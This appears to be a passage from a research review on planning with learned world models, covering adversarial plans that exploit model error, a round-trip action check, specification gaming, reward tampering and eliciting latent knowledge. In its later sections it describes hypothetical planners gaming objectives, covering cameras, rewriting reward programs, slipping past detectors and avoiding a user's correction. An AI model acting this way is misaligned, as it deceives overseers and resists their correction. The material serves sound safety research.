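On Wall, with DINO-WM and CEM, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations. It fell to 0.39 after 30 iterations, although the predicted cost had kept falling, and a 60-iteration search ended at 0.28. The adversarial rate after 30 iterations was 52%. These figures imply that CEM solved about 120 of the 148 test problems at some point, but only about 58 with its final plan. Stopping every search after 11 iterations would have solved only about 83, because CEM finds and loses solutions at different times on different problems.

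Some of the loss could be luck. If each iteration's plan had an independent 80% chance of solving a problem, nearly every problem would have a working plan at some point in 30 iterations, but the final plan would still fail 20% of the time, even without any exploitation. Luck can't explain why average success falls as the search goes on, though.

Executing 50 candidates from a single iteration and comparing their predicted and true costs gives more direct evidence. At iteration 10 on Wall, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did. By then the search was selecting mostly on model error, which is expected once the remaining candidates differ little in reality.

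Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the adversarial rate ranged from 0% to 68%. CEM with DINO-WM lost no solved problems on PushT or in a maze, while MPPI with the same model lost 68% on Wall. Six combinations lost at most 8%, and Tian and colleagues conclude that the other seven need repair. The rate also varied between models on the same task. With CEM on Wall, it was 52% for DINO-WM and 14% for JEPA-WM.

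### Missed plans and misjudged plans

A bad planner can have a low adversarial rate, because a search that never finds a working plan has no working plan to lose. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of each failure by using the planner's own cost function to score a plan that they know works. If this plan gets a lower predicted cost than every candidate recorded from the search, they call the failure a search failure. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure, because the model ranked at least one candidate as high as the working plan or higher.

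On 64 PushT problems with DINO-WM, 17 of CEM's 20 failures were search failures, which is consistent with the low adversarial rates on PushT. But on Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, the known solution never had a lower cost than CEM's candidates. The cost formula was sound on these tasks. When Jia and colleagues applied it to the real final frames, it ranked a successful plan ahead of a failed one 94% of the time, compared with 54% on predicted frames, which is about the same as guessing. Averaging 30 recorded action sequences from similar situations, without using the model, solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. Using the model to choose among the recorded sequences solved at most 87.

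Their finding that 19 of 25 failures on Wall were search failures is compatible with the high adversarial rates, because both findings can be true even of one problem. Suppose CEM finds a working plan with a predicted cost of 5, then moves to a failing plan with a cost of 3, while a scripted route through the door would have scored 2. CEM has replaced a working plan with a failing one, and it has also missed a plan with a lower predicted cost than either. Classifying this as a search failure doesn't mean that a longer search would find the missed plan, and on Wall with DINO-WM, doubling the number of iterations made the results worse.

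### Why failing plans look normal

Picking out the failing plans before executing them would take less effort. Tian and colleagues tried to do this using the predicted cost and novelty scores, which measure how much a predicted state differs from the training data. Neither differed much between failing and working plans.

The predicted cost is uninformative because the search has already lowered it for every plan it returns. A novelty score that examines only the predicted state will also miss the error in an adversarial plan, because the error is in the prediction that the plan's actions lead to that state. The state itself can look completely familiar, since the model predicts that the plan will end near the encoding of the goal image, an ordinary picture of a dot at its goal.

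Jing and Boularias (2025) had more success with a detector of this type in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*. They added it to planning with DINO-WM and got better results from limited data. This may be because a poorly trained model drifts into states that look strange, while a well-trained model's remaining errors lead to familiar states.

Limiting actions to the range in the recordings raised success from 0.39 to 0.52 on Wall, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. A limit on single actions doesn't rule out a bad combination of permitted ones. For example, if no action may exceed 2 units, a plan can still move the dot 20 units too far with 25 extra pushes of 0.8 units each.

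### Wrong position labels on Wall

Wall had the highest adversarial rates, so Tian and colleagues looked for the cause there and found a mistake in the training data. DINO-WM's latent state combines image features with the agent's recorded position. For every unit of action, the dot moves two units in the images, but its recorded position changes by only one.

The model learned both rates, so it predicts that an action moves the dot only half as far as it really does. Suppose the goal is 20 units away. Actions that add up to 10 would move the dot to the goal, but the model would predict that the dot gets only halfway. Actions that add up to 20 bring the predicted position to the goal but send the real dot 20 units past it, unless a wall stops it. The adversarial plans exploited this error by using actions that were too large.

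The validation loss, the model's error on recordings set aside from training, had looked normal. These recordings presumably contained the same mistake, so a model that reproduced it would have a low loss. Image quality hadn't revealed the problem either. On Wall, Zhou and colleagues had reported a similarity of 0.997 between predicted and real images, where 1 means identical.

Further training on positions corrected with the simulator lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success rate from 0.39 to 0.82. Reading the correct positions from the recorded images worked about as well, with an adversarial rate of 3% and a success rate of 0.85. On 50 problems, the same training gave a success rate of 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with corrected ones, so extra training alone does not explain the improvement.

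With the simulator's corrections, the share of problems that CEM solved at some iteration rose only from about 0.81 to 0.86. CEM had already found most of the solutions with the original model, so the gain came mainly from keeping the search from moving away from them in later iterations.

A model's validation loss can fall while its adversarial rate rises. LeWM's released TwoRoom model contains layers that rescale their inputs using stored averages. Recomputing those averages reduced the validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

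### Reading the actions back

Most model errors will have causes that are harder to correct than a wrong label. Tian and colleagues therefore also propose the round-trip check, a repair that leaves the world model unchanged. The world model predicts states from a plan's actions. A small second network then infers the actions from those predicted states, and the planner penalises any difference between the inferred actions and those in the plan.

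The second network, g, takes two consecutive latent states and outputs the sum of the five actions between them. It learns from recorded frames, for which the actions are known. For a plan a with H blocks of actions, write s(a_t) for the sum of the actions in block t. The disagreement is

r(a) = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s(a_t)‖²,

and the planner minimises

C_pred(a) + λ·r(a), with λ = β·σ(C_pred)/σ(r).

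Here σ is the standard deviation over the current iteration's candidates. The ratio puts the two terms on the same scale, so β is the only setting to tune.

Suppose the actions in one block add up to 10 units to the right, but the model predicts that the dot moves only as far as 4 units of action would take it. The network estimates 4 from the predicted movement, so the block contributes a squared disagreement of (10 − 4)² = 36. A plan whose predicted movements match its actions has almost no disagreement.

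The check doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to change the ranking, which happens if

λ·[r(adversarial) − r(working)] > C_pred(working) − C_pred(adversarial).

If the working plan has a predicted cost of 5 and a disagreement of 1, and the adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a disagreement of 4, the planner will choose the working plan for any λ above 2/3.

The network learned from the same mislabelled positions as the world model, so it might not have helped on Wall. It did help, possibly because the latent state also contains image features, in which the dot moves at the correct rate. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost still carried over to the true cost with the check, compared with 44% without it.

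*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had proposed a similar penalty with the same kind of adaptive weight, and reported improvements on six tasks with four world models. The main difference is that ACID tries to recover each individual action, and two states five actions apart may not contain enough information to do that. For example, if a dot moves along a line, the actions 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 both move it 5 units. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) likewise found that variations within a block have little distinguishable effect on the learned dynamics.

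On TwoRoom, a network that predicted the sum explained 96% of its variation, while one that predicted the separate actions did no better than always guessing the mean. Making the second network over twenty times larger barely helped. Tian and colleagues used ACID's target and reported weights with their own network, so this is not a test of ACID's complete system.

| Method, without replanning | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
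|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM stopped early | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| CEM with three times as many candidates | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| CEM with separate actions read back | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

A penalty on disagreement within an ensemble of five predictors reached 0.61 on Wall. The round-trip check needs only one small network, which trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube. It lengthened planning by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

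The check can miss prediction errors because it compares the predicted states with the actions, not with reality. If a gripper misses a cube but the model predicts that the cube moves with it, the predicted arm may still move exactly as commanded. The network could then infer the right actions from the predicted states, and the check would miss the error. The gain on Cube shows that many of the failures there were detectable, but not that this kind was.

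### Where the check helps

The other eleven combinations show the check's limits more clearly. The table is sorted by adversarial rate, which Tian and colleagues measured without the check.

| Adversarial rate | Planner | Task and model | Success with the check | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | MPPI | Wall, DINO-WM | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 47% | CEM | Reacher (two-jointed arm), LeWM | 0.41 | 0.37 |
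| 32% | MPPI | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 17% | MPPI | Cube, LeWM | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 14% | CEM | Wall, JEPA-WM | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 8% | CEM | PushT, LeWM | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 7% | CEM | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 7% | MPPI | TwoRoom, LeWM | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6% | CEM | PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 0% | CEM | PushT, DINO-WM | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0% | CEM | Maze, DINO-WM | 0.92 | 1.00 |

All seven planners with high rates improved with the check, five of them significantly. None of the six with low rates improved significantly, and success on PushT with JEPA-WM dropped by 15 percentage points. An engineer should therefore run the execution test first and add the check only where the rate is high. Reacher is an exception. Its rate was 47%, but the check raised success by only 4 percentage points. Its actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up within a block.

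Replanning reduces the need for the check on some tasks, though on Cube the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81. On Wall, success with and without the check differed by only 0.01 (0.88 against 0.89), partly because the released protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. The check did help the first plan on Wall, which solved 0.66 of the problems instead of 0.54, but CEM without the check caught up after making a second plan. A high success rate with replanning can therefore hide many bad individual plans, which matters if a bad first plan could do damage.

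Replanning more often does not always help either. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) found that average success with standard CEM fell from 61.5% to 40.5% when the agent replanned after every block of actions instead of every five. In the same work, a network trained to infer actions from pairs of states made very poor predictions when the states were ten steps apart. A round-trip check would probably have the same problem if a model predicted in longer steps.

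These results all come from simulators, mostly on simple tasks, and nobody has yet shown that a rate of around 10% is the right dividing line elsewhere. The test is also hard to run on a physical robot. Executing 30 plans for each of 148 problems takes 4,440 runs, or 74 hours at one minute each, and someone has to restore the start state every time. Executing only the plans from iterations 5, 10, 20 and 30 would take about 10 hours. This could underestimate the rate but not overestimate it, because the test would miss problems that the search solved and then lost between those iterations.

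### What a success criterion leaves out

*Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) recomputes the planner's cost on the real outcome. This is a weaker test than the task's own success criterion because it still relies on the model's encoder. A criterion based on the simulator's coordinates can catch a plan that achieves a low latent cost while the dot is in the wrong place, but not one that exploits something both the cost and the criterion omit.

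The usual success criteria ignore much of what a plan does. According to *Zhengrong* (2026), a Cube problem counts as solved if the cube is within 4 centimetres of its goal, and a TwoRoom problem if the dot is within 16 pixels. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* notes that the arm's final position doesn't matter on Cube. A plan that knocked over other objects on a real table could therefore still pass.

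Small changes to the success criterion affect the result. When Jia and colleagues executed CEM's lowest-cost candidate on 64 PushT problems, 53 attempts put the block in place, but only 44 met a criterion that also required the pusher to end at its goal position. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (Zhang, Chandra and da Silva, 2026) distinguishes reaching the goal at any time in an episode from being there at the end. A robot that carries a cup to the right spot and then drops it meets only the first standard.

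Suppose a planner has to clear cups from a table. After 10 iterations, its plan puts them in the crate, and after 30 iterations, its plan sweeps them onto the floor. If the criterion is an empty table, both plans pass and the adversarial rate is zero. Both would also pass the round-trip check, because the predicted movements match the actions. To detect specification gaming, someone has to compare the executed plans with the intended outcome.

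### Sampling and reviewing executed plans

The designer should write down the intended outcome before anyone watches a plan run, including conditions that seem too obvious to mention. For the cups, the conditions might be that they end up in the crate unbroken and that nothing else falls over. Reviewers need to see the whole execution, not just the final frame, and from at least one angle that the planner's camera lacks. Otherwise they can't see the floor either. A simulator can also list every object that moved or broke. It is better to hide the predicted score from reviewers so that a good one doesn't influence them.

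Reviewing a random sample of the plans that passed the success criterion shows how common gaming is. If 60 randomly sampled plans all turn out as intended, the designer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of passing plans game the objective. To find more problems, reviewers should also check suspicious plans, such as those that changed many objects or used unusual movements. Counting these with the random sample would exaggerate the estimated rate of gaming.

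For example, suppose 1,000 plans pass and software flags 50 because something outside the objective changed. Reviewers watch all 50 and find 10 that gamed the objective. They also watch 100 of the other 950, chosen at random, and find one more. One in 100 suggests about 9.5 cases among the 950, so the estimated total is 19.5, or about 2% of the passing plans. Dividing the 11 cases found by the 150 plans reviewed would overstate the share at 7%. The 2% estimate is rough, since finding one case in 100 is consistent with a true share of up to about 5% of the unflagged plans.

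The execution test already saves a plan from every iteration, so reviewers can also watch an early successful plan and the final one for the same problem. They can measure the share of problems where the early plan produced the intended outcome but the final plan only satisfied the criterion. If that share grows with the number of iterations, further search is making specification gaming worse, even if the adversarial rate stays at zero.

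Reviewers should record unfamiliar plans that work well separately, so that nobody rules out good plans, such as the tray of cups, along with bad ones, such as the cups on the floor. When a plan games the objective, the designer can add the condition that the objective lacks, then run the same problems again with some new ones in case the planner finds another way to game it.

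## Rechecking the objective when the model improves

An objective that works with one world model can fail with a more accurate one. Better predictions remove plans that succeed only in the model, but they can also reveal plans that the cruder model missed and that satisfy a narrow objective in the real world.

### Three plans and three models

In a made-up case, a robot has to tidy a table, and the objective scores the final camera image from 0 to 1. Plan A tidies the table. Plan B covers the camera with a picture of a perfectly tidy table. Plan C piles everything into a tower, which falls over. Model 1 wrongly predicts that the tower will stand, and it can't predict what a covered camera shows. Model 2 predicts the fall correctly but still can't predict what a covered camera shows. Model 3 predicts both correctly.

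| Plan | Value to the designer | Real camera score | Score predicted by Model 1 | Score predicted by Model 2 | Score predicted by Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tidy the table | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, cover the camera | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| C, build a tower | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The planner chooses C with Model 1, A with Model 2 and B with Model 3. The average prediction error over the three plans falls from 0.48 to 0.23 to 0, but the value of the outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and then falls to 0.

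For any plan, the gap between what the model predicts and what the designer gets is the sum of two parts:

predicted score − value = (predicted score − real score) + (real score − value).

The first part is the world model's error and the second is the objective's. For plan C under Model 1 they are 0.75 and 0, which is model exploitation. For plan B under Model 3 they are 0 and 1, which is specification gaming. A better world model reduces only the first part. For plan B under Model 2 they are −0.7 and 1, so the model's missing information about cameras masked most of the objective's error.

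The order in which a model improves also matters. If Model 1 had learned about cameras before towers, the planner would have gone straight from C to B, and learning about towers afterwards would have changed nothing.

The change can also be sudden. While training raises plan B's predicted score from 0.3 to 0.89, the planner keeps choosing A and passes every test of its behaviour. Once the score passes 0.9, the planner switches to B and the value of the outcome drops to zero. Comparing predicted and true scores gives no warning, because they are now equal for plan B.

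Model 2 avoided plan B by luck, and its errors could just as easily have hidden a fourth plan worth 0.98, so none of this is a reason to keep a model inaccurate. If the real score always matched the designer's value, a thorough search with a perfect model would find the best plan available.

### Evidence from more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern in trained agents. They built four environments with faulty reward functions and varied the agents' capability by changing model capacity, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the stated reward but less of the true one. They also found thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed abruptly and the true reward fell sharply, much like the switch from plan A to plan B.

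None of the four is the accuracy of a planner's world model. Observation noise is the closest, since less noise gives an agent a better idea of the current state. But a planner can know the current state exactly and still mispredict what an action will do.

Some of the planning experiments described earlier changed the predictions. Lutter and colleagues and Alrasheed and colleagues replaced learned models with the simulator, but they measured rewards or goals reached, so a plan that gamed the objective would have counted as a success. Singh's comparison of LeWM versions is more suggestive, because the version with the least accurate one-step predictions did best on distant goals, but the versions may have differed in other ways.

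Neither Pan and colleagues nor these planning studies tested the claim directly. A direct test would keep the objective and the search fixed, train world models on increasing amounts of data, and score each executed plan on both the objective and a measure of the intended outcome that the planner never uses. The simulator could serve as a perfect model. If the three-plan example describes a common pattern, scores on the objective should keep rising as the models become more accurate, while scores on the intended outcome eventually fall.

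### Tampering with the reward or with the camera

Plan B satisfies the objective by interfering with how the robot measures success. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of interference. An agent can change the reward function, for instance by altering the program that computes it or the feedback that trains it. It can also leave the program alone and falsify its input. For example, a self-driving car could use a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. One of their examples of falsified input is a picture in front of a camera.

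Whether a planner gains from changing its reward function depends on which reward function it uses to score predicted states. Here s_t is the predicted state at time t, Θ_t is the reward function in force at that time, and k is the present. A planner that maximises predicted future reward signals adds up R(s_t; Θ_t), so it gains from any plan that makes later reward functions return higher rewards. A planner that applies the present reward function to predicted states adds up R(s_t; Θ_k), so it gains nothing from changing later reward functions, because it doesn't use them.

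Suppose a robot gets one point for every cup in a crate, and a program counts the cups in a camera image of the crate. There are five cups.

| Plan | Predicted reward signal | Present function applied to the predicted image | Present function applied to the predicted cup positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put five cups in the crate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Change the program so that it outputs 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
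| Cover the camera with a picture of eight cups in a crate | 8 | 8 | 0 |

A planner that scores the signal changes the program, and one that applies the current function to the image covers the camera. Only the planner that scores the cups' positions moves the cups.

DINO-WM and LeWM are of the middle type. They score plans by applying a fixed distance formula to predicted latent states, so a plan to alter the formula would not score better for doing so, but holding a physical picture of the goal in front of the camera would satisfy it. If the world model instead learned to predict the reward program's output, the planner would belong in the first column, and a more accurate model would better predict the benefit of changing the program.

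Scoring with the present function can create a new incentive, which is to keep that function in force. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and walking past the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the function itself by standing on certain tiles. They compare three agents:

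- An agent that maximises future reward signals changes the function so that both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its present function, and takes into account that a corrected function would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function but plans as if that function will govern all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

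A CEM planner resembles the third agent because it scores a fixed sequence of actions as if nothing will change them later. The result holds only if the reward depends only on the state and the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people could read the function and react to it, for example, the agent might gain from changing it.

Falsified inputs need a different remedy. Everitt and colleagues discuss a proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the state instead of from its observations, as in the last column of the cups table. An agent that has just covered its own camera should still believe that the crate is empty. But this works only if the reward function reads those beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can look for beliefs that the function misreads. Even if the function reads them correctly, the objective is still incomplete,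 since five broken cups in the crate score 5.

A learned reward model can also overrate outcomes unlike its training examples, even if people's feedback is flawless. A sufficiently capable planner could obtain a copy of the reward model, search it for the outcome with the highest score and then plan how to bring that outcome about. Scoring with the present function doesn't prevent this, because that function contains the mistake. Normally people would rate the strange outcome lower, and further training would correct the reward model. But the correction comes too late if the first execution does irreversible damage, and a planner that predicts the correction may score higher by preventing it. Filtering out strange outcomes is easier than scoring them reliably, but it has the same drawback as the penalties on unfamiliar plans.

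Planners that output 25 small movements of a gripper can't do any of this. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that the agents of their time were mostly incapable of serious tampering. Their argument concerns what an objective would reward if a planner became able to tamper.

### Asking the model what it predicts

Scoring cup positions instead of images requires getting the positions out of the world model. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a research problem around this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, a planner operates a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a camera's view and a possible action sequence, and outputs a predicted video of what would follow. The planner searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high score from a reward model trained on people's judgements.

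1. Some action sequences lead to video that looks good although the diamond is gone, because somebody has replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera.
2. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge only the video.
3. A strong enough search will find such sequences if they score well.
4. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering.
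5. If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there and get an honest answer, they could reject these plans without understanding how the tampering worked.

The proposed remedy is to attach a "reporter" to the predictor. This is an additional output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions in ordinary language. People can train it on simple cases in which they are sure what happened, in the hope that it will then answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

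Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, looks up what the predictor represents. If the predictor stores what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would say. Suppose the predictor's calculations imply a 5% chance that the diamond is still there, but a person watching the video would put it at 98%. Asked whether the diamond is there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". A planner guided by the simulator's answers would have as much incentive to tamper as before.

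Their method is to propose a way of training the direct translator and then look for any plausible situation in which the proposal fails. The table gives five of their proposals.

| Proposal | Why it might help | Situation in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person tampers in a way that fools other people, then labels the result | Simulating the people who were fooled gives wrong answers | The reporter simulates a more thorough observer, who still has only human concepts |
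| AI assistants teach people more about the world before they label | People can judge more complicated plans | Teaching people everything the predictor has learned costs far more than training the predictor |
| Penalise complicated reporters | A translator needs definitions, not a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's model is so large that the translation is the more complicated of the two |
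| Penalise computation | A translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training questions are easy enough that simulating a person is cheaper |
| Penalise waiting for the finished video | The theft happens before the video shows its effects | The predictor can tell that people will be fooled before it can tell whether the theft will happen |

After publishing the original report, the Alignment Research Center discussed suggested remedies in *ELK prize results*. One suggestion was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on video. The center replied that a human simulator could add variety by picking at random among the explanations that fit the video. The center's later approach, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, aims to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will really stay from a prediction that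 it will only appear to stay.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the agent's own model, given what the agent observes. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training data is right. An agent can fit these labels by learning which code is correct or by learning what the engineer would say. These lead to different labels only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

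If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally will provably reproduce those mistakes. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. This applies to any training method that has no preference among agents that perform equally well on the training data.

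The second result shows that training may produce the imitator, but not how often. This rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone. It leaves open methods that examine an agent's internal calculations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest using to provide feedback. Their proofs assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address what the Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, called the core difficulty, which is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

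### Objections to the argument

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as they can think of one plausible case in which it fails. They think ordinary training could plausibly produce a direct translator most of the time, because the predictor has already computed what happens. They still consider the worst case because a method that works at today's level of capability might stop working later with little warning.

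Step 4 of the argument is also open to question. *Core assumptions of ELK* explains that the problem assumes the predictor "knows" whether the diamond is in the vault. This seems reasonable for a predictor that can foresee the effects of an elaborate break-in, but less so for the planners tested so far. In the example of the cups on the floor, a model can correctly predict the image of the empty table without representing the floor, and no reporter could extract information about the broken cups from such a model. The remedy is useful for a model good enough to represent the harm, so the need for it grows as models improve.

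Another objection is that people could install more sensors. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are worthwhile, but they don't want safety to depend on them, because the planner can gain by fooling any sensor that counts towards the score.

Experiments on elicitation have mostly used language models. Cywiński (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, asked an auditor to uncover a model's hidden knowledge. Techniques that examine the model's internals consistently raised the auditor's success rate, but they were less effective than having the model continue an opening the auditor had written. These results are encouraging for secrets that researchers planted and can put into words, but they are little evidence about a world model that represents a camera's surroundings in terms no person uses.

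### Better models as a basis for better constraints

Improving the model can also make safeguards more effective. Model 2 doesn't represent a covered camera, so a rule against covering the camera would have no effect. Model 3 can predict which plans break the rule. If the planner discards those plans, it chooses A again, for a value of 0.9, and it can also find good plans that Model 2 misjudged. Similarly, the side-effect penalties discussed earlier can't protect a vase that the model doesn't represent.

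Yann LeCun has made this idea central to his plans for AI. His 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a planner in which part of the cost function is hard-wired, so neither training nor the system itself can change that part. He later called the approach "objective-driven AI" and proposed adding guardrails, which are further objectives that every plan must satisfy whatever task the user sets. He thinks such a system is easier to control than a language model because it checks the predicted consequences of an action against the guardrails before it acts.

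The design addresses some of the problems above. A fixed cost applied to predicted states removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function. The guardrails apply to every task, so users don't have to remember to mention them. But the guardrails are part of the objective, and like any objective they can leave things out. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to write a hard-wired cost that would make a very capable system treat people well.

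Guardrails also have to connect human concepts to the model's latent states. Enforcing a rule against covering the camera requires a detector that can recognise a covered camera from a list of numbers. As in the reporter problem, a detector trained on examples that people can judge may learn to recognise only the tampering they would notice.

The search then favors plans that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 99% of the plans that cover the camera. If the planner considers 300 such plans, about three get through. Each scores 1.0, so the planner picks one of them over plan A, which scores 0.9. A limit on commands doesn't depend on such a detector. If the limit keeps the arm from reaching the camera, the arm can't cover it, whatever the model predicts.

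LeCun's argument is strongest when violations are easy to define and detect, and when engineers can add a missing rule after a harmless failure. His critics' argument is strongest when the planner is better than people at finding exceptions, or when the first exception does serious damage.

### Checks before a new model goes into use

Neither a lower prediction error nor a higher score shows that the objective still works, so engineers should retest it whenever they adopt a new world model. Some of the tests don't need the new model and could have been run while the planner was still using Model 1. For example, engineers can hold a picture in front of the camera, or sweep some plastic cups onto the floor, and compute the objective on the resulting image. If that image scores 1.0 and a properly tidied table scores 0.9, the objective has a fault that a better model may eventually expose.

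This covers only the tricks that the designer can think of. The designer can also write down a plan that uses one of these tricks and have each new model score it without executing it. Plan B's predicted score might be 0.3 with one version, 0.6 with the next and 0.8 with a third. The planner would choose A with all three, but the trend shows that the objective needs repair before B's score reaches 0.9.

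To find other tricks, engineers can run the same search with the old and new models on a fixed set of problems and compare the winning plans. The most informative plans are those that rank first under the new model but ranked low under the old one, as plan B did. Some will be good plans that ranked too low under the old model, so people have to review what happens when the plans are executed, as before, using a simulator if the damage could be serious.

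The reviewers' camera should not contribute to the objective. If its images affected the score, search over an accurate enough model would find plans that look successful on both cameras but aren't, and the reviewers would lose their independent view of the table.
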